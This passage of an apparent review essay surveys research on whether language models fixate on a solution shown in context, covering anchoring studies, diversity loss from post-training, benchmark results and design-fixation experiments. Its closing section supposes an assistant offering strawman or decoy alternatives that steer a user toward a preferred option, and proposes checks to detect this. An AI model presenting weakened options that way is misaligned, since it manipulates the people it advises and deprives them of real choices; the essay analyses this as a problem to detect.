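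2. Text in the context has a similar effect on answers that are not numbers.
3. A solution in the context therefore makes proposals with the same main idea more likely.
4. This remains true when the user asks for a different solution.

The 2025 and 2026 studies support the claim about numbers, at least for the models they tested. Shaki and colleagues found some evidence beyond numbers when they asked GPT-3 whether a sequence of widely spaced letters could form a word. For four-letter words, its average confidence in the right answer was 0.56 after an unrelated word and 0.76 after a related one. The effect disappeared when the earlier word appeared without a sentence or question around it. However, recognising a word is a very different task from choosing how to speed up a website.

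None of these studies tests whether the effects found with numbers and words also occur with solutions. An anchor can shift an estimate slightly, but a proposal either depends on the cache or it doesn't, so the shift would be in the probability of proposing a cache. The size of that shift depends on how likely the model was to propose one anyway. Suppose the developer's code doubles the odds of a cache. If the odds were even, the share of proposals that use a cache rises from 50% to 67%. If the odds were 1 to 20, it rises only from about 5% to 9%.

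A strong learned preference might also make a model less influenced by the solution it is shown. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while less confident models were susceptible even when they were accurate. If the same is true of design, a model that nearly always suggests caches would be hard to draw towards an unusual solution, but only because it already prefers caches, which doesn't help the developer.

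The numerical studies provide even less evidence about how models respond when explicitly asked for something different, because the models were prompted for the best estimate, never for a number far from the anchor. A model that follows an anchor when not told to avoid it can still move away from it on request. Testing this requires an experiment in which a model is shown a real solution and asked for another.

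### The pull of the model's own answers

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng and colleagues expect a model's early ideas to influence its later ones. If the first fitness product on a list is a smart device that tracks the user's progress, later products may track progress too. But a model also needs access to its earlier ideas to avoid repeating them.

Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared answers that a model wrote independently with answers it wrote while it could see its earlier ones. For the second kind, the model either listed all its answers in a single pass or added them one at a time to the existing set. Both methods produced more varied answers than independent writing did, at similar quality. If a model's earlier answers mainly pulled later ones towards them, the independent answers should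 have been more varied.

A model's first answer may still pull later ones toward it. Asking for several answers also means asking the model not to repeat itself, and that instruction could outweigh the pull. To measure the pull alone, an experimenter would have to keep the request the same and replace the model's first answer with a different one.

In Huang and colleagues' work on Llama, the model first answered "higher" or "lower" and then estimated the number of fjords, with its first answer still in the context. The patching experiment showed that this answer had hardly any influence on the estimate, while the anchor in the user's question had much more. This is only weak evidence about design proposals, because a one-word answer gives a model little to repeat. A full proposal for a cache might have more effect.

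*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, but measured their confidence, not their ideas. It predicted that models would grow more confident over five turns as they built on their own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead became less confident, mainly on open-ended questions, where its average confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. On factual and technical questions, confidence was already between 98% and 100%, so it had almost no room to rise.

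### What post-training removes

The strongest evidence for a learned preference comes from experiments that show the model no example. Karouzos and colleagues, who found that the finished versions of Olmo 3 kept little more than a third of the base model's variety in meaning, examined 13 versions of the model to see where the rest went. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks:

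| Version | Fine-tuning on example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The choice of example answers seems to affect variety a great deal. The reasoning version lost most of its variety as soon as it learned from examples written entirely by two other AI models. The direct version started from that narrowed model, learned from examples with a wider range of sources, and typically regained about 40% of the lost variety. Preference tuning then removed much of that gain. The version that used only reinforcement learning kept nearly all its variety but was far less reliable, solving between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for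 the reasoning version.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was narrowing the answers. They made the reasoning models skip that step by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Variety barely changed, while accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers. They concluded that the loss of variety is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not in the format of its replies. Switching off reasoning is therefore unlikely to give developers more varied proposals.

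The study compared only final answers, so it could not show whether a model that recommends a cache every time had considered prebuilt pages in its reasoning and rejected them. The results of Troshin and Fokkens also suggest that a model may still be able to produce the less typical answers, but with too low a probability for them to appear often by chance.

How much this loss matters depends on the task, because some of the missing answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two tests of writing short programs, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among incorrect programs. Writing a short, precisely specified program leaves less room for different approaches than fixing a slow website does, so these figures probably understate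 the loss for design questions.

### Does rewarding good answers cause collapse?

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model to maximise its expected reward, which is the average reward of its answers weighted by how often it gives them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this goal itself leads to collapse. They study a simplified model that chooses directly among finished answers. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then the odds between two answers change during training as follows:

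d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a model proposes prebuilt pages with probability 0.5, a combined query with probability 0.3 and a useless rewrite with probability 0.2. The two good proposals each earn a reward of 1 and the rewrite earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each good proposal has an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying probability by advantage gives 0.10 for prebuilt pages and 0.06 for the combined query, so training shifts the odds towards prebuilt pages, although the two proposals are equally good. This widens the gap in probability, which favours prebuilt pages further.

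Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their equation supports. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. In the example, the advantage of the good proposals also shrinks as the model stops suggesting the rewrite, so the shift slows.

Many training methods also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. The model that best balances reward against this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their starting odds, but a small difference in reward can change the odds a lot. If β is 0.1 and one of two initially equally likely answers has a reward 0.2 higher than the other, the odds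 in its favour become exp(2), or about 7 to 1.

Such differences can come from the people who rate the answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research by Zhang and others, who found that raters tend to prefer the more typical of two equally correct answers. A model trained on these ratings would come to favour a cache over an equally good but less familiar idea.

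The results from Olmo 3 suggest that reinforcement learning needn't cause much collapse in practice. Its developers didn't penalize moving away from the starting model, which is when Sinha and colleagues' argument should apply best, yet reinforcement learning alone left 93% of the variety. The effect was much larger in some cases, such as the school mathematics problems, where the direct version lost 37% of the base model's variety at this stage. Longer training might also have produced more collapse.

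Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of the answer. In the example, the reward for prebuilt pages becomes 1/0.5 = 2, and the reward for the rarer combined query becomes 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In theory, training then makes each answer's probability proportional to its original reward. In a small grid world with four equally good regions, the standard method concentrated on one region, while the corrected method covered all four. Applying this to design proposals would require a program that can detect when two differently worded proposals contain the same idea.

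### Too uniform or too varied

Whether a model's output has too little variety depends on what it is compared with. Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with its own base model. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared the continuations that open models wrote with those in their training data. The models' continuations covered a narrower range than the training data in all three model families it tested, with every decoding method it used.

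Skobelev and colleagues argue that such narrowing is not inevitable. They measure the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same, and divide the model's figure by the figure for people:

R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) ÷ (chance that two people's answers match)

If people choose equally often among four ideas, two people agree a quarter of the time. If the model chooses equally often between two of those ideas, two of its answers match half the time, and R is 2. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

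They argue mathematically that fine-tuning on a limited number of examples can make a model's answers either too similar or too varied. Random differences between training runs make the answers more similar on average. A model that gives too little probability to the most common answers will be more varied, which can outweigh the effect of the randomness. As the model gets better at predicting people's answers, both errors must shrink. The gap between the probability that two model answers match and the probability that two people's answers match is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

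Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level. With fewer examples, one model initially became more uniform.

The starting points for programming problems ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, on both sides of 1. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike in structure than people's, while both Qwen models' programs were less alike. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models closer to the human level. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety in the Qwen models may have come from faulty code.

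This work shows that training on enough varied human answers can restore variety. It doesn't refute the arguments about rewards, because a model trained on ratings learns to give answers that raters score highly. If raters prefer typical answers, more ratings will teach the model that preference more precisely.

### Four thousand design ideas

In *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, Ma, Grandi and colleagues compared GPT-4, in a version from June 2023, with people on five engineering problems: a light exercise device for travellers, a device that spreads a thin layer of powder, a new way to measure time, a milk frother, and a machine that folds towels. GPT-4 produced 50 solutions per problem under each of 16 combinations of settings and prompts, or 4,000 in total. Online workers wrote the human solutions, 100 per problem, in 2019, before they could have used such a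 model.

The human solutions were more diverse than GPT-4's on all five topics, under every prompt and setting, even when the prompt included three human solutions as examples. The other prompts included no human examples, so fixation on a shown solution can't explain the gap there. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect, and the default settings gave the most diverse results.

Another possible explanation, besides a learned preference, is that the model's earlier output affected its later solutions. In most conditions, Ma and colleagues asked for five solutions and then repeatedly for five more, with all the earlier ones still in the context. To isolate the learned preference, they would have needed to collect a single solution from each of many new conversations.

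The diversity measures were also based on embeddings, which respond to wording as well as ideas. The prompting method with the highest average diversity had GPT-4 write 50 solutions and then expand each one with more detail and reasoning. The expansion could have made the descriptions less alike without changing the main ideas. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings correctly identified every GPT-4 solution in the test set, which could reflect a difference in style, content or both.

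GPT-4 is an old model, but *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer evaluation. Models repeatedly returned to familiar kinds of solution, which the paper calls fixation. Convergence alone doesn't show whether a model is following an example, its own earlier ideas or a preference from training.

A crowd may also be the wrong comparison for the developer with the slow shop. Ma and colleagues compared one model with many people, who each brought different knowledge and habits to the task. The developer would more likely ask one colleague, whose fifth idea can also look a lot like the first.

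## What models do when the existing solution is in front of them

Few experiments give a model a working solution and then ask for a different one. CreativeMath, the mathematics benchmark with five criteria for telling two solutions apart, is the closest to the developer's request. Ye, Gu and colleagues used it in 2024 to test ten models, including GPT-4o and two small models trained for mathematics.

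### Four hundred competition problems

The test had 400 problems, 50 from each of eight competitions ranging from a middle-school contest to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each prompt contained the criteria, a problem and at least one solution posted online, followed by a request for a novel solution "distinct from the given ones". A problem with three known solutions appeared in three prompts, which showed one, two and all three of them. Each model answered each of the 605 prompts once.

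One problem asks for the largest power of 2 that divides 13⁴ − 11⁴. A solution in the prompt factors the number:

13⁴ − 11⁴ = (13² + 11²) × (13 + 11) × (13 − 11) = 290 × 24 × 2

These factors are divisible by 2 once, three times and once, respectively, so the answer is 2⁵, or 32. Another solution in the same prompt stops factoring one step earlier and works with 290 × 48, which is almost the same method. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better by looking at remainders after division.

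The researchers deleted any passage in which a model explained why its solution was new, so that the explanation wouldn't sway the judges. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the remaining text. A solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it. A correct solution counted as distinct if at least two of them found it different from the ones in the prompt.

| Model | Correct | Correct and distinct | Distinct, as a share of correct |
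|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 67% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59% | 49% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 47% | 33% | 70% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 43% | 29% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 30% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 63% | 31% | 49% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56% | 27% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 38% | 13% | 33% |
| InternLM2-Math 20B | 40% | 12% | 30% |

About half of GPT-4o's correct answers repeated a method from the prompt, which gave it a low score for distinctness. Weak mathematical ability doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o gave about as many correct answers as Claude 3 Opus and had the best published result of the ten models on a standard mathematics test. The two models trained for mathematics repeated methods most often. Ye, Gu and colleagues suggest that specialised training made them less flexible, but these two models were also the smallest in the test, so their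 size could be the reason.

Different models often found different new solutions. On 17 prompts, all eight general-purpose models gave a solution that counted as distinct. When the researchers compared two models' solutions to these prompts, between 6% and 47% were judged similar, depending on the pair of models. A developer whose first assistant suggests three caches may benefit from asking a second, although these 17 problems may have unusually many solutions, since every model succeeded on them.

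### When the prompt contains more solutions

Models generally gave more correct answers when they saw more solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was correct on 68% of the prompts with one solution, 71% with two, 79% with three and 100% with four. But only eight problems had four solutions, so each one accounts for 12.5 points of the last figure. The problems also differ from one group to the next, because a prompt can contain four solutions only if people have posted four.

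Models tended to propose a smaller share of distinct solutions when fewer known solutions were left out of the prompt. For five of the ten models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, the share was lowest when the prompt contained every solution in the collection. GPT-4o's share fell from 58% with two solutions left out to 47% with none left out. In contrast, Mixtral and the two mathematics models had their highest shares when the prompt contained every solution. The figures for Yi-1.5 are inconsistent, since its overall share is 68% but its share in each of the three published groups is below 53%.

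A fall like GPT-4o's can happen without fixation. If a problem has three standard methods and the prompt contains all of them, even an unbiased designer has fewer new methods left to find. The groups also contain different problems. The collection held only one solution for 246 of the 400 problems, so a prompt with "every known solution" usually contained just one. Comparing the same problems with one, two and three solutions shown would have been cleaner.

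The models gave a larger share of distinct solutions on harder problems. With one solution in the prompt, that share averaged 55% for the easiest competition and 83% for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, although the models answered far fewer of the Olympiad problems correctly (35%, against 72%). Ye, Gu and colleagues think that hard problems push models away from familiar strategies. The type of answer could also matter. Olympiad problems mostly ask for proofs, and two long proofs that rely on the same idea can easily differ in their intermediate steps, which is enough to make them distinct under the criteria.

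### Why these scores don't measure fixation

The models never received the problems without existing solutions, so the experiment can't show how much those solutions influenced them. GPT-4o may have factored a number because it had just read a solution that did so, or it may have factored it anyway. The second explanation is plausible because the prompts showed the earliest posted solutions first, and those are often the most obvious ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 96% also doesn't prove that it was less influenced by the examples, since it may have tended towards different solutions without them. The criteria are also permissive, so some of the 96% are probably variants.

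Correctness is doubtful too, because every prompt gave away the answer. The judges were told to check only whether a new solution led to the same result as the known ones, and a model can reach the right result by copying it. In the problem above, Gemini 1.5 Pro checked whether 8, 16 and 32 divide the number. It wrote the remainder of 11² as 5 instead of 25 and concluded that 32 does not divide the number. That would make the answer 16, but Gemini answered 32, and all three judges accepted the solution as correct and new. The method is a sound and real alternative, and with the right remainder it shows that 32 does divide the number. The judges did unanimously reject a muddled solution by Yi-1.5 that also ended with 32.

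Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the top scorer and one of the judges. Its judgments alone can't have decided the result, because at least one other judge had to agree that a solution was distinct. And GPT-4o scored poorly even though GPT-4, a closely related model, was on the panel.

About 95% of the distinct solutions also differed from every other human solution in the collection, which Ye, Gu and colleagues take as a sign that models can surpass human ingenuity. However, 400 of the 605 prompts already included every solution in the collection, so any distinct solution to one of those prompts passed the wider comparison automatically.

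### The same test on newer models

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test as one of eight creativity tasks for 17 models, the newest from April 2025. It kept 373 of the problems and the original request, but changed the judging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone decided whether a solution was correct, and was instructed to check the logic of proofs. It agreed with people on 91% of a sample of 78 solutions. Three judges again decided distinctness by majority, this time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows ten of the models.

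| Model | Correct | Distinct, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 12% |

DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models, gave a solution that was correct and different from those shown for 80% of the prompts, compared with 30% for GPT-4o a year earlier. Some of this improvement came from solutions being correct more often, but GPT-4.1 also repeated the shown methods much less often than GPT-4o.

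The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, though. Llama 3 70B scored 83% for distinctness in the first study, and its successor of the same size scored 21% in the second. This could be because the newer model repeats what it is shown more often, or because the second study's judges were stricter. People don't fully agree about distinctness either. When several judged the same 48 solutions, their agreement was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

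Hou and colleagues didn't add a condition without examples, so their results still don't show whether models repeated a method because they had seen it or because they would have used it anyway. The results do show that models that are about equally accurate can differ in how often they find a different method. Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku were correct about as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they repeated a shown method far more often.

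### A launcher built to ChatGPT's instructions

Unlike a competition problem, a design project can continue for days after the first answer, and the existing solution may be one that the assistant itself proposed. In *ChatGPT as an inventor*, Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT lead one of six teams in a 48-hour contest to build a device that shoots a foam dart as far as possible. Its two teammates, both recent engineering graduates, built what it told them to and reported the results, but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. The other teams each had two final-year mechanical engineering students. The contest took place in October 2023, and ChatGPT's team mostly used GPT-4.

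ChatGPT proposed five designs and chose one powered by compressed air. When the team reported a broken pump and parts that didn't fit, it switched to a spring. The spring launcher first shot 5 metres, then 12 after several improvements. When the distance levelled off, ChatGPT acknowledged this but recommended more testing, fine-tuning, practice and a more aerodynamic dart, which the rules didn't allow. It proposed a launcher with elastic bands only after the team told it that performance had reached a plateau and asked to test one more of the original ideas.

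Ege and colleagues call this design fixation and compare ChatGPT to a novice designer. But the team had not asked for another mechanism until that message, and refining a working launcher is a reasonable way to make it shoot further. When the team did ask, ChatGPT complied at once. The elastic launcher reached 10 metres, though not in a straight line, so it counts as an alternative under the working definition. The request was easy to meet because ChatGPT had listed elastic launchers at the start and the team pointed it back to that list.

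ChatGPT gave up on compressed air too easily. It didn't look for a way around the problem with the parts, although the workshop had 3D printers and other machines that might have solved it. The winning students used compressed air and shot their dart almost 38 metres. ChatGPT's team went back to the spring and came second with 14.8 metres. Perhaps ChatGPT mainly followed the tone of the latest message, proposing a new mechanism when told that a design had failed and an adjustment when told how far the dart had gone.

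The human teams also spent much of their time on refinement. One of them made nine prototypes, seven of which refined an existing design. ChatGPT's team made 15 prototypes, and seven of them explored something new, as many as the winners and more than any other team. Some of that exploration happened because the organisers had decided that the team should ask for another concept. These results come from a single run, and a second conversation could have gone differently.

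### New surfaces on an old chair

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, asked ten novice designers to create innovative office chairs with GPT-4o and the image generator Midjourney. The brief didn't include an existing chair, so the study is better evidence of models' typical answers than of the effect of showing them a solution. Still, its examples are useful because many of the designs look new at first glance.

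Several of the 96 designs were standard office chairs with a different surface, such as blocks of colour in the style of the painter Mondrian or a puzzle pattern. A designer who wanted a soft, cosy chair inspired by a cloud got sleek descriptions that suited a technology company, apparently because "cloud" also means cloud computing. Another designer asked for ideas for a pet area in a home office, but ChatGPT kept suggesting features for office chairs, and the earlier part of the conversation may have anchored it.

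The puzzle chair is a variant of the old chair. It has the same structure, so someone who didn't find the old chair comfortable won't find this one comfortable either. GPT-4o's text described a chair with interlocking pieces that people could take apart, but the designer pointed out that it didn't explain how this would work.

Chen and colleagues also compared the designs with 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design award. ChatGPT's descriptions used 266 different terms for functions and looks, the award entries used 398, and 86 terms appeared in both. About 68% of ChatGPT's terms were unique to its set, compared with 78% of the award entries' terms. The set with more terms always scores higher on this measure, because the number of shared terms is the same for both. The award set also contained more chairs, and they came from a contest that selects for good design, while the ten beginners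 had about half an hour.

The researchers also offered the beginners an optional method for combining a chair with another idea, which may have encouraged the new surfaces. The study therefore can't establish how much of the sameness came from the models, but it does show that a description can change a great deal while the underlying design stays the same.

### Anchors in the user's own words

A request can contain an anchor even if the user doesn't paste in a solution. While preparing their contest, Ege and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often fixated on the last machine in a list of available tools. If the list ended with a 3D printer, it suggested 3D-printing every prototype, and if the list ended with a laser cutter, it suggested laser-cutting them. The researchers replaced the list with a general description of the workshop. They don't give any counts, but the observation is interesting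 because a machine's position in a list has nothing to do with how suitable it is, whereas the developer's code contains real information about the shop.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) traced the influence of an example picture on people's prompts, and then on the generated images and the people's own sketches. In May 2023, they gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch characters for a "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent" chatbot. Everyone saw the example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to work without help, 20 to use Google's image search and 20 to use Midjourney version 4.

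The Midjourney group wrote 117 prompts, and 66.6% used robot-related terms or words copied from the brief. The most common word was "robot", which doesn't occur in the written brief. Participants probably took it from the picture, or from a general association between chatbots and robots. Of the 468 images Midjourney returned, 206 showed humanoid robots similar to the example. One participant started with "intelligent robot", found that the results looked intelligent but not kind, and tried "caring robot" next.

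The 66.6% is an upper estimate of fixation in the prompts, because using a word from the brief can be sensible, as when someone who has to draw a kind character types "kind".

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues measured fixation by counting how many of the robot's 14 features appeared in each image and sketch. For 82 sketches, they compared this score with the score of the images the person had seen just before drawing. The two scores correlated at 0.56, so people who had seen more robot-like images tended to draw more robot-like characters. The images may have influenced the sketches, but a person who had already decided on a robot would both ask for images of robots and draw one.

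The random assignment gives better evidence that the tool had an effect. People with Midjourney copied more of the example's features than people without help, but so did people with image search. The estimated effects were similar (0.32 and 0.27 on the statistical model's scale, with largely overlapping uncertainty ranges). Searching for pictures of an idea one already has may therefore increase fixation whether or not AI makes the pictures.

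Some people moved away from the robot and then fixated on a generated image. One participant typed "goddess" and drew three similar faces that closely resembled Midjourney's results. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. The feature count doesn't detect it, because these faces have little in common with the robot. The same could happen to a developer whose assistant moves from caches to prebuilt pages and then offers only prebuilt pages.

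The wording of the request can also introduce an anchor. "What could I use instead of this cache server?" encourages suggestions of other places to store query results, while "How could the product pages load faster?" doesn't assume that the solution involves storing them. If the developer asks about cache servers, deleting the code from the prompt won't remove the anchor.

### Agents that start from a baseline

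AI agents that improve existing software also have a solution in front of them, and tests of these agents include much newer models. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 hours, without internet access, to improve a working recommender system, a program that chooses which products or videos a user sees. It tested seven agents, each combining agent software with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash, on six recommender systems, and ran each pairing of agent and system three times. The agents beat the baseline in 35 of the 42 pairings, and the average improvement was 16.1%.

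Tian and colleagues then had an LLM classify the 4,425 experiments in the agents' logs by what each one changed.

| Type of change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Combining the predictions of several models | 59.0% |
| Tuning numerical settings | 26.2% |
| Changing the training procedure | 6.6% |
| New kinds of input | 4.2% |
| New model structure | 3.1% |
| New training objective | 1.0% |

The agents changed the recommendation algorithm itself in only 8.3% of the experiments. In the other 91.7%, they combined models, tuned them or changed how they were trained. That share was over 80% for every pairing of model and agent software.

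Even those 8.3% include changes that kept the main idea of the baseline. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 added information about each item's content to a system that had relied on item numbers. This improved the validation score by 6.6%, compared with 3.4% for the best change to the training settings. The change was useful, but it was a variant by the working definition because the core of the system stayed the same.

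The count probably makes the agents look more conservative than they were. An agent can test another way of combining finished models much faster than it can build and train a new one, so the share of time spent on new algorithms may have been higher than 8.3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash did all the classification, although it was also one of the models tested. The agents were also asked to improve the baseline, which tuning often did, and had no instruction to leave it.

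Tian and colleagues also rated the novelty of the final programs from 0 to 4, on a scale adapted from Bhushan and colleagues' work on machine-learning contests. The average was 2.42, where 2 means the agent mainly added standard components. More novel programs tended to bring larger improvements, with a correlation of 0.79. This doesn't prove that novelty caused the gains, since some baselines had much more room for improvement than others, which may have led agents to make bolder changes.

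A further experiment tested whether agents lacked ideas or the skill to carry them out. DeepSeek V4 Flash either worked as before, first brainstormed eight ideas and selected two or three, or received a library of ideas from research papers and winning contest entries. Brainstorming raised the average score by less than 1% and novelty by about 0.2 points. The library raised the score by 14.2% and novelty by 0.76 points.

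Tian and colleagues conclude that coming up with ideas is the main bottleneck. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the library contained methods that had already worked elsewhere, while the agent had to guess which of its own ideas were good. But the agent could implement different ideas once it had them. The weak effect of brainstorming also matters to the developer, who asks for several ideas in much the same way, and a longer list doesn't help much if the ideas on it are all similar.

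### New mathematics in 2026

Chen and colleagues argue that generative models' designs stay within the bounds of their training data. As a general limit on what models can do, this is hard to reconcile with the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which came out of work with the AI model Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote about it in July of that year in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The conjecture states that if a map moves the points of a space according to polynomial formulas, and a certain determinant calculated from the formulas' derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can undo the map. The counterexample proves this false in three or more dimensions.

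Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to check, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The problem was still open, so the model could not have copied the answer from a textbook.

Published discoveries are evidence that models can find new solutions, but they don't show what a model does by default when someone shows it a cache. In an open problem, familiar answers have already failed and a quick check exposes a wrong one, so the search has to continue. In the developer's conversation, another cache would make the pages faster, and there is no check that would rule it out. Published discoveries are also selected for success, while the developer usually reads only the first reply. If that reply contains three caches, the model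 may still be able to propose something else.

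## Weak options and strawmen

A reply can move away from the cache and still leave the developer without a real choice. Suppose an assistant proposes building the product pages in advance, but says to generate them all overnight and adds that prices could then be a day old. The main idea is new, but no shop would replace hour-old prices with day-old ones. The shop could easily fix this by rebuilding each page when its data changes, but the developer rejects the proposal and rules out an idea that could have worked.

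### Three conditions

A proposal is a strawman if it meets three conditions:

1. It rests on a different main idea from the shown solution.
2. As presented, it clearly loses to the shown solution.
3. A stronger version of the same idea was within reach.

The overnight pages meet all three conditions. The first condition excludes variants, so a badly described cache is only a bad variant. The third needs a limit, because almost any idea improves with a month of work. A reasonable limit is what the same model can do with the same information when asked to develop that one idea. Motive is not a condition, because the developer loses the option whatever caused the weak description, and a single reply is poor evidence of motive.

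An alternative offered in good faith can still be worse than the recommended option. For example, a reply that recommends a cache might also suggest a faster database server, giving its monthly price and estimated gain. If the cache is still cheaper, the developer knows why it is the better choice. An unworkable option, such as a single prebuilt page for a shop that shows each customer different prices, fails however well the reply describes it.

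A decoy is an option that someone adds to steer the choice towards another one. A hosting company might list a slow server at the same price as a fast one, so that the fast one looks like a bargain. The company can describe the slow server accurately and in full, so a decoy needn't be a strawman. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between magazine subscriptions. Half of them saw a decoy, and some had help from Google's Gemini Flash. The experiment tests whether an assistant helps people who face somebody else's decoy. There seems to be no direct test of whether assistants put decoys into their own recommendations.

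The one-line suggestion to rewrite the site in a faster language is a different idea and clearly loses, but whether it is a strawman depends on what makes the pages slow. If the database accounts for nearly all of the delay, no rewrite will fix the pages, and the suggestion is unworkable. If the code that assembles the page also takes a good part of the time, the developer could rewrite only that code and keep the old tests, as Sumner did with Bun. That would be a serious though expensive option, and the one-line version would be a strawman of it. The developer has to measure how long each part takes to know which case applies.

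### Two checks

The first check is to develop every option with equal effort. Each idea gets a new conversation, the same facts about the shop and the same questions: what changes, what the first step is, how much time it should save, what it costs and how it could fail. The cache has to go through this too, or the comparison will be between working code with a settled expiry time and two sentences about prebuilt pages.

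In the second check, someone compares the options without knowing which one is the developer's. The descriptions must be similar in length, appear in random order, and not reveal that the cache is the developer's.

Suppose ten developers compare the cache with the overnight pages, and one prefers the pages. Ten others compare the cache with a developed version of the pages, in which each page updates when its price changes, and five prefer the pages. A result like this would show that the original proposal was a strawman. If only one developer in the second group preferred the pages, the idea would be an honest but inferior alternative, or an unworkable one if it broke a constraint.

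The checks have drawbacks. A blind comparison hides the real advantage that the developer's cache already works, so the list of questions should include how much work switching would take. Giving every option equal effort can also lead the assistant to oversell them all. The question about how an option could fail is meant to limit this.

Leaving the comparison to an LLM judge would be risky. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people and 15 models choose between the two original options in a moral dilemma and two added ones. The models picked an added option 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had. People did so 60% and 62% of the time. The options written by people and by GPT-5 belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model may favour text that reads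 like a model's, which would put a cache that the developer described at a disadvantage.

### Dummy alternatives in software records

An architecture decision record is a short document that states a software design choice and the reasons for it. *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide on Martin Fowler's website, recommends listing all the serious alternatives with their pros and cons. ozimmer.ch's *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)* (2023) lists the "Dummy Alternative" among the ways such records go wrong. Similar to a strawman, this is an option that doesn't work in the given context, which the writer makes up so that the preferred option looks better and the team seems to have compared several.

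The guide's example is a record of the choice to use PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The only alternative the record lists is writing a new database from scratch, rejected because it would take time and effort. It doesn't mention any other existing databases.

This example shows a gap in the three conditions. A team can't do much to strengthen the plan to write its own database, so the plan may not be a strawman, and the problem is instead which rivals were chosen. An assistant could likewise offer the developer three carefully described ideas that were never going to work well and leave out the combined query. A reviewer who judged the proposals one at a time would miss the omission. Comparing them with what the model suggests when given only the task would show which stronger ideas are missing.

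ozimmer.ch also warns against records that give only the advantages of the chosen option, and against marketing language. Both can make a sound alternative lose even if its own description is fair. The guide asks authors to consider at least two options for each issue. This is sensible advice, but an author who has only one serious option then has a reason to invent another.

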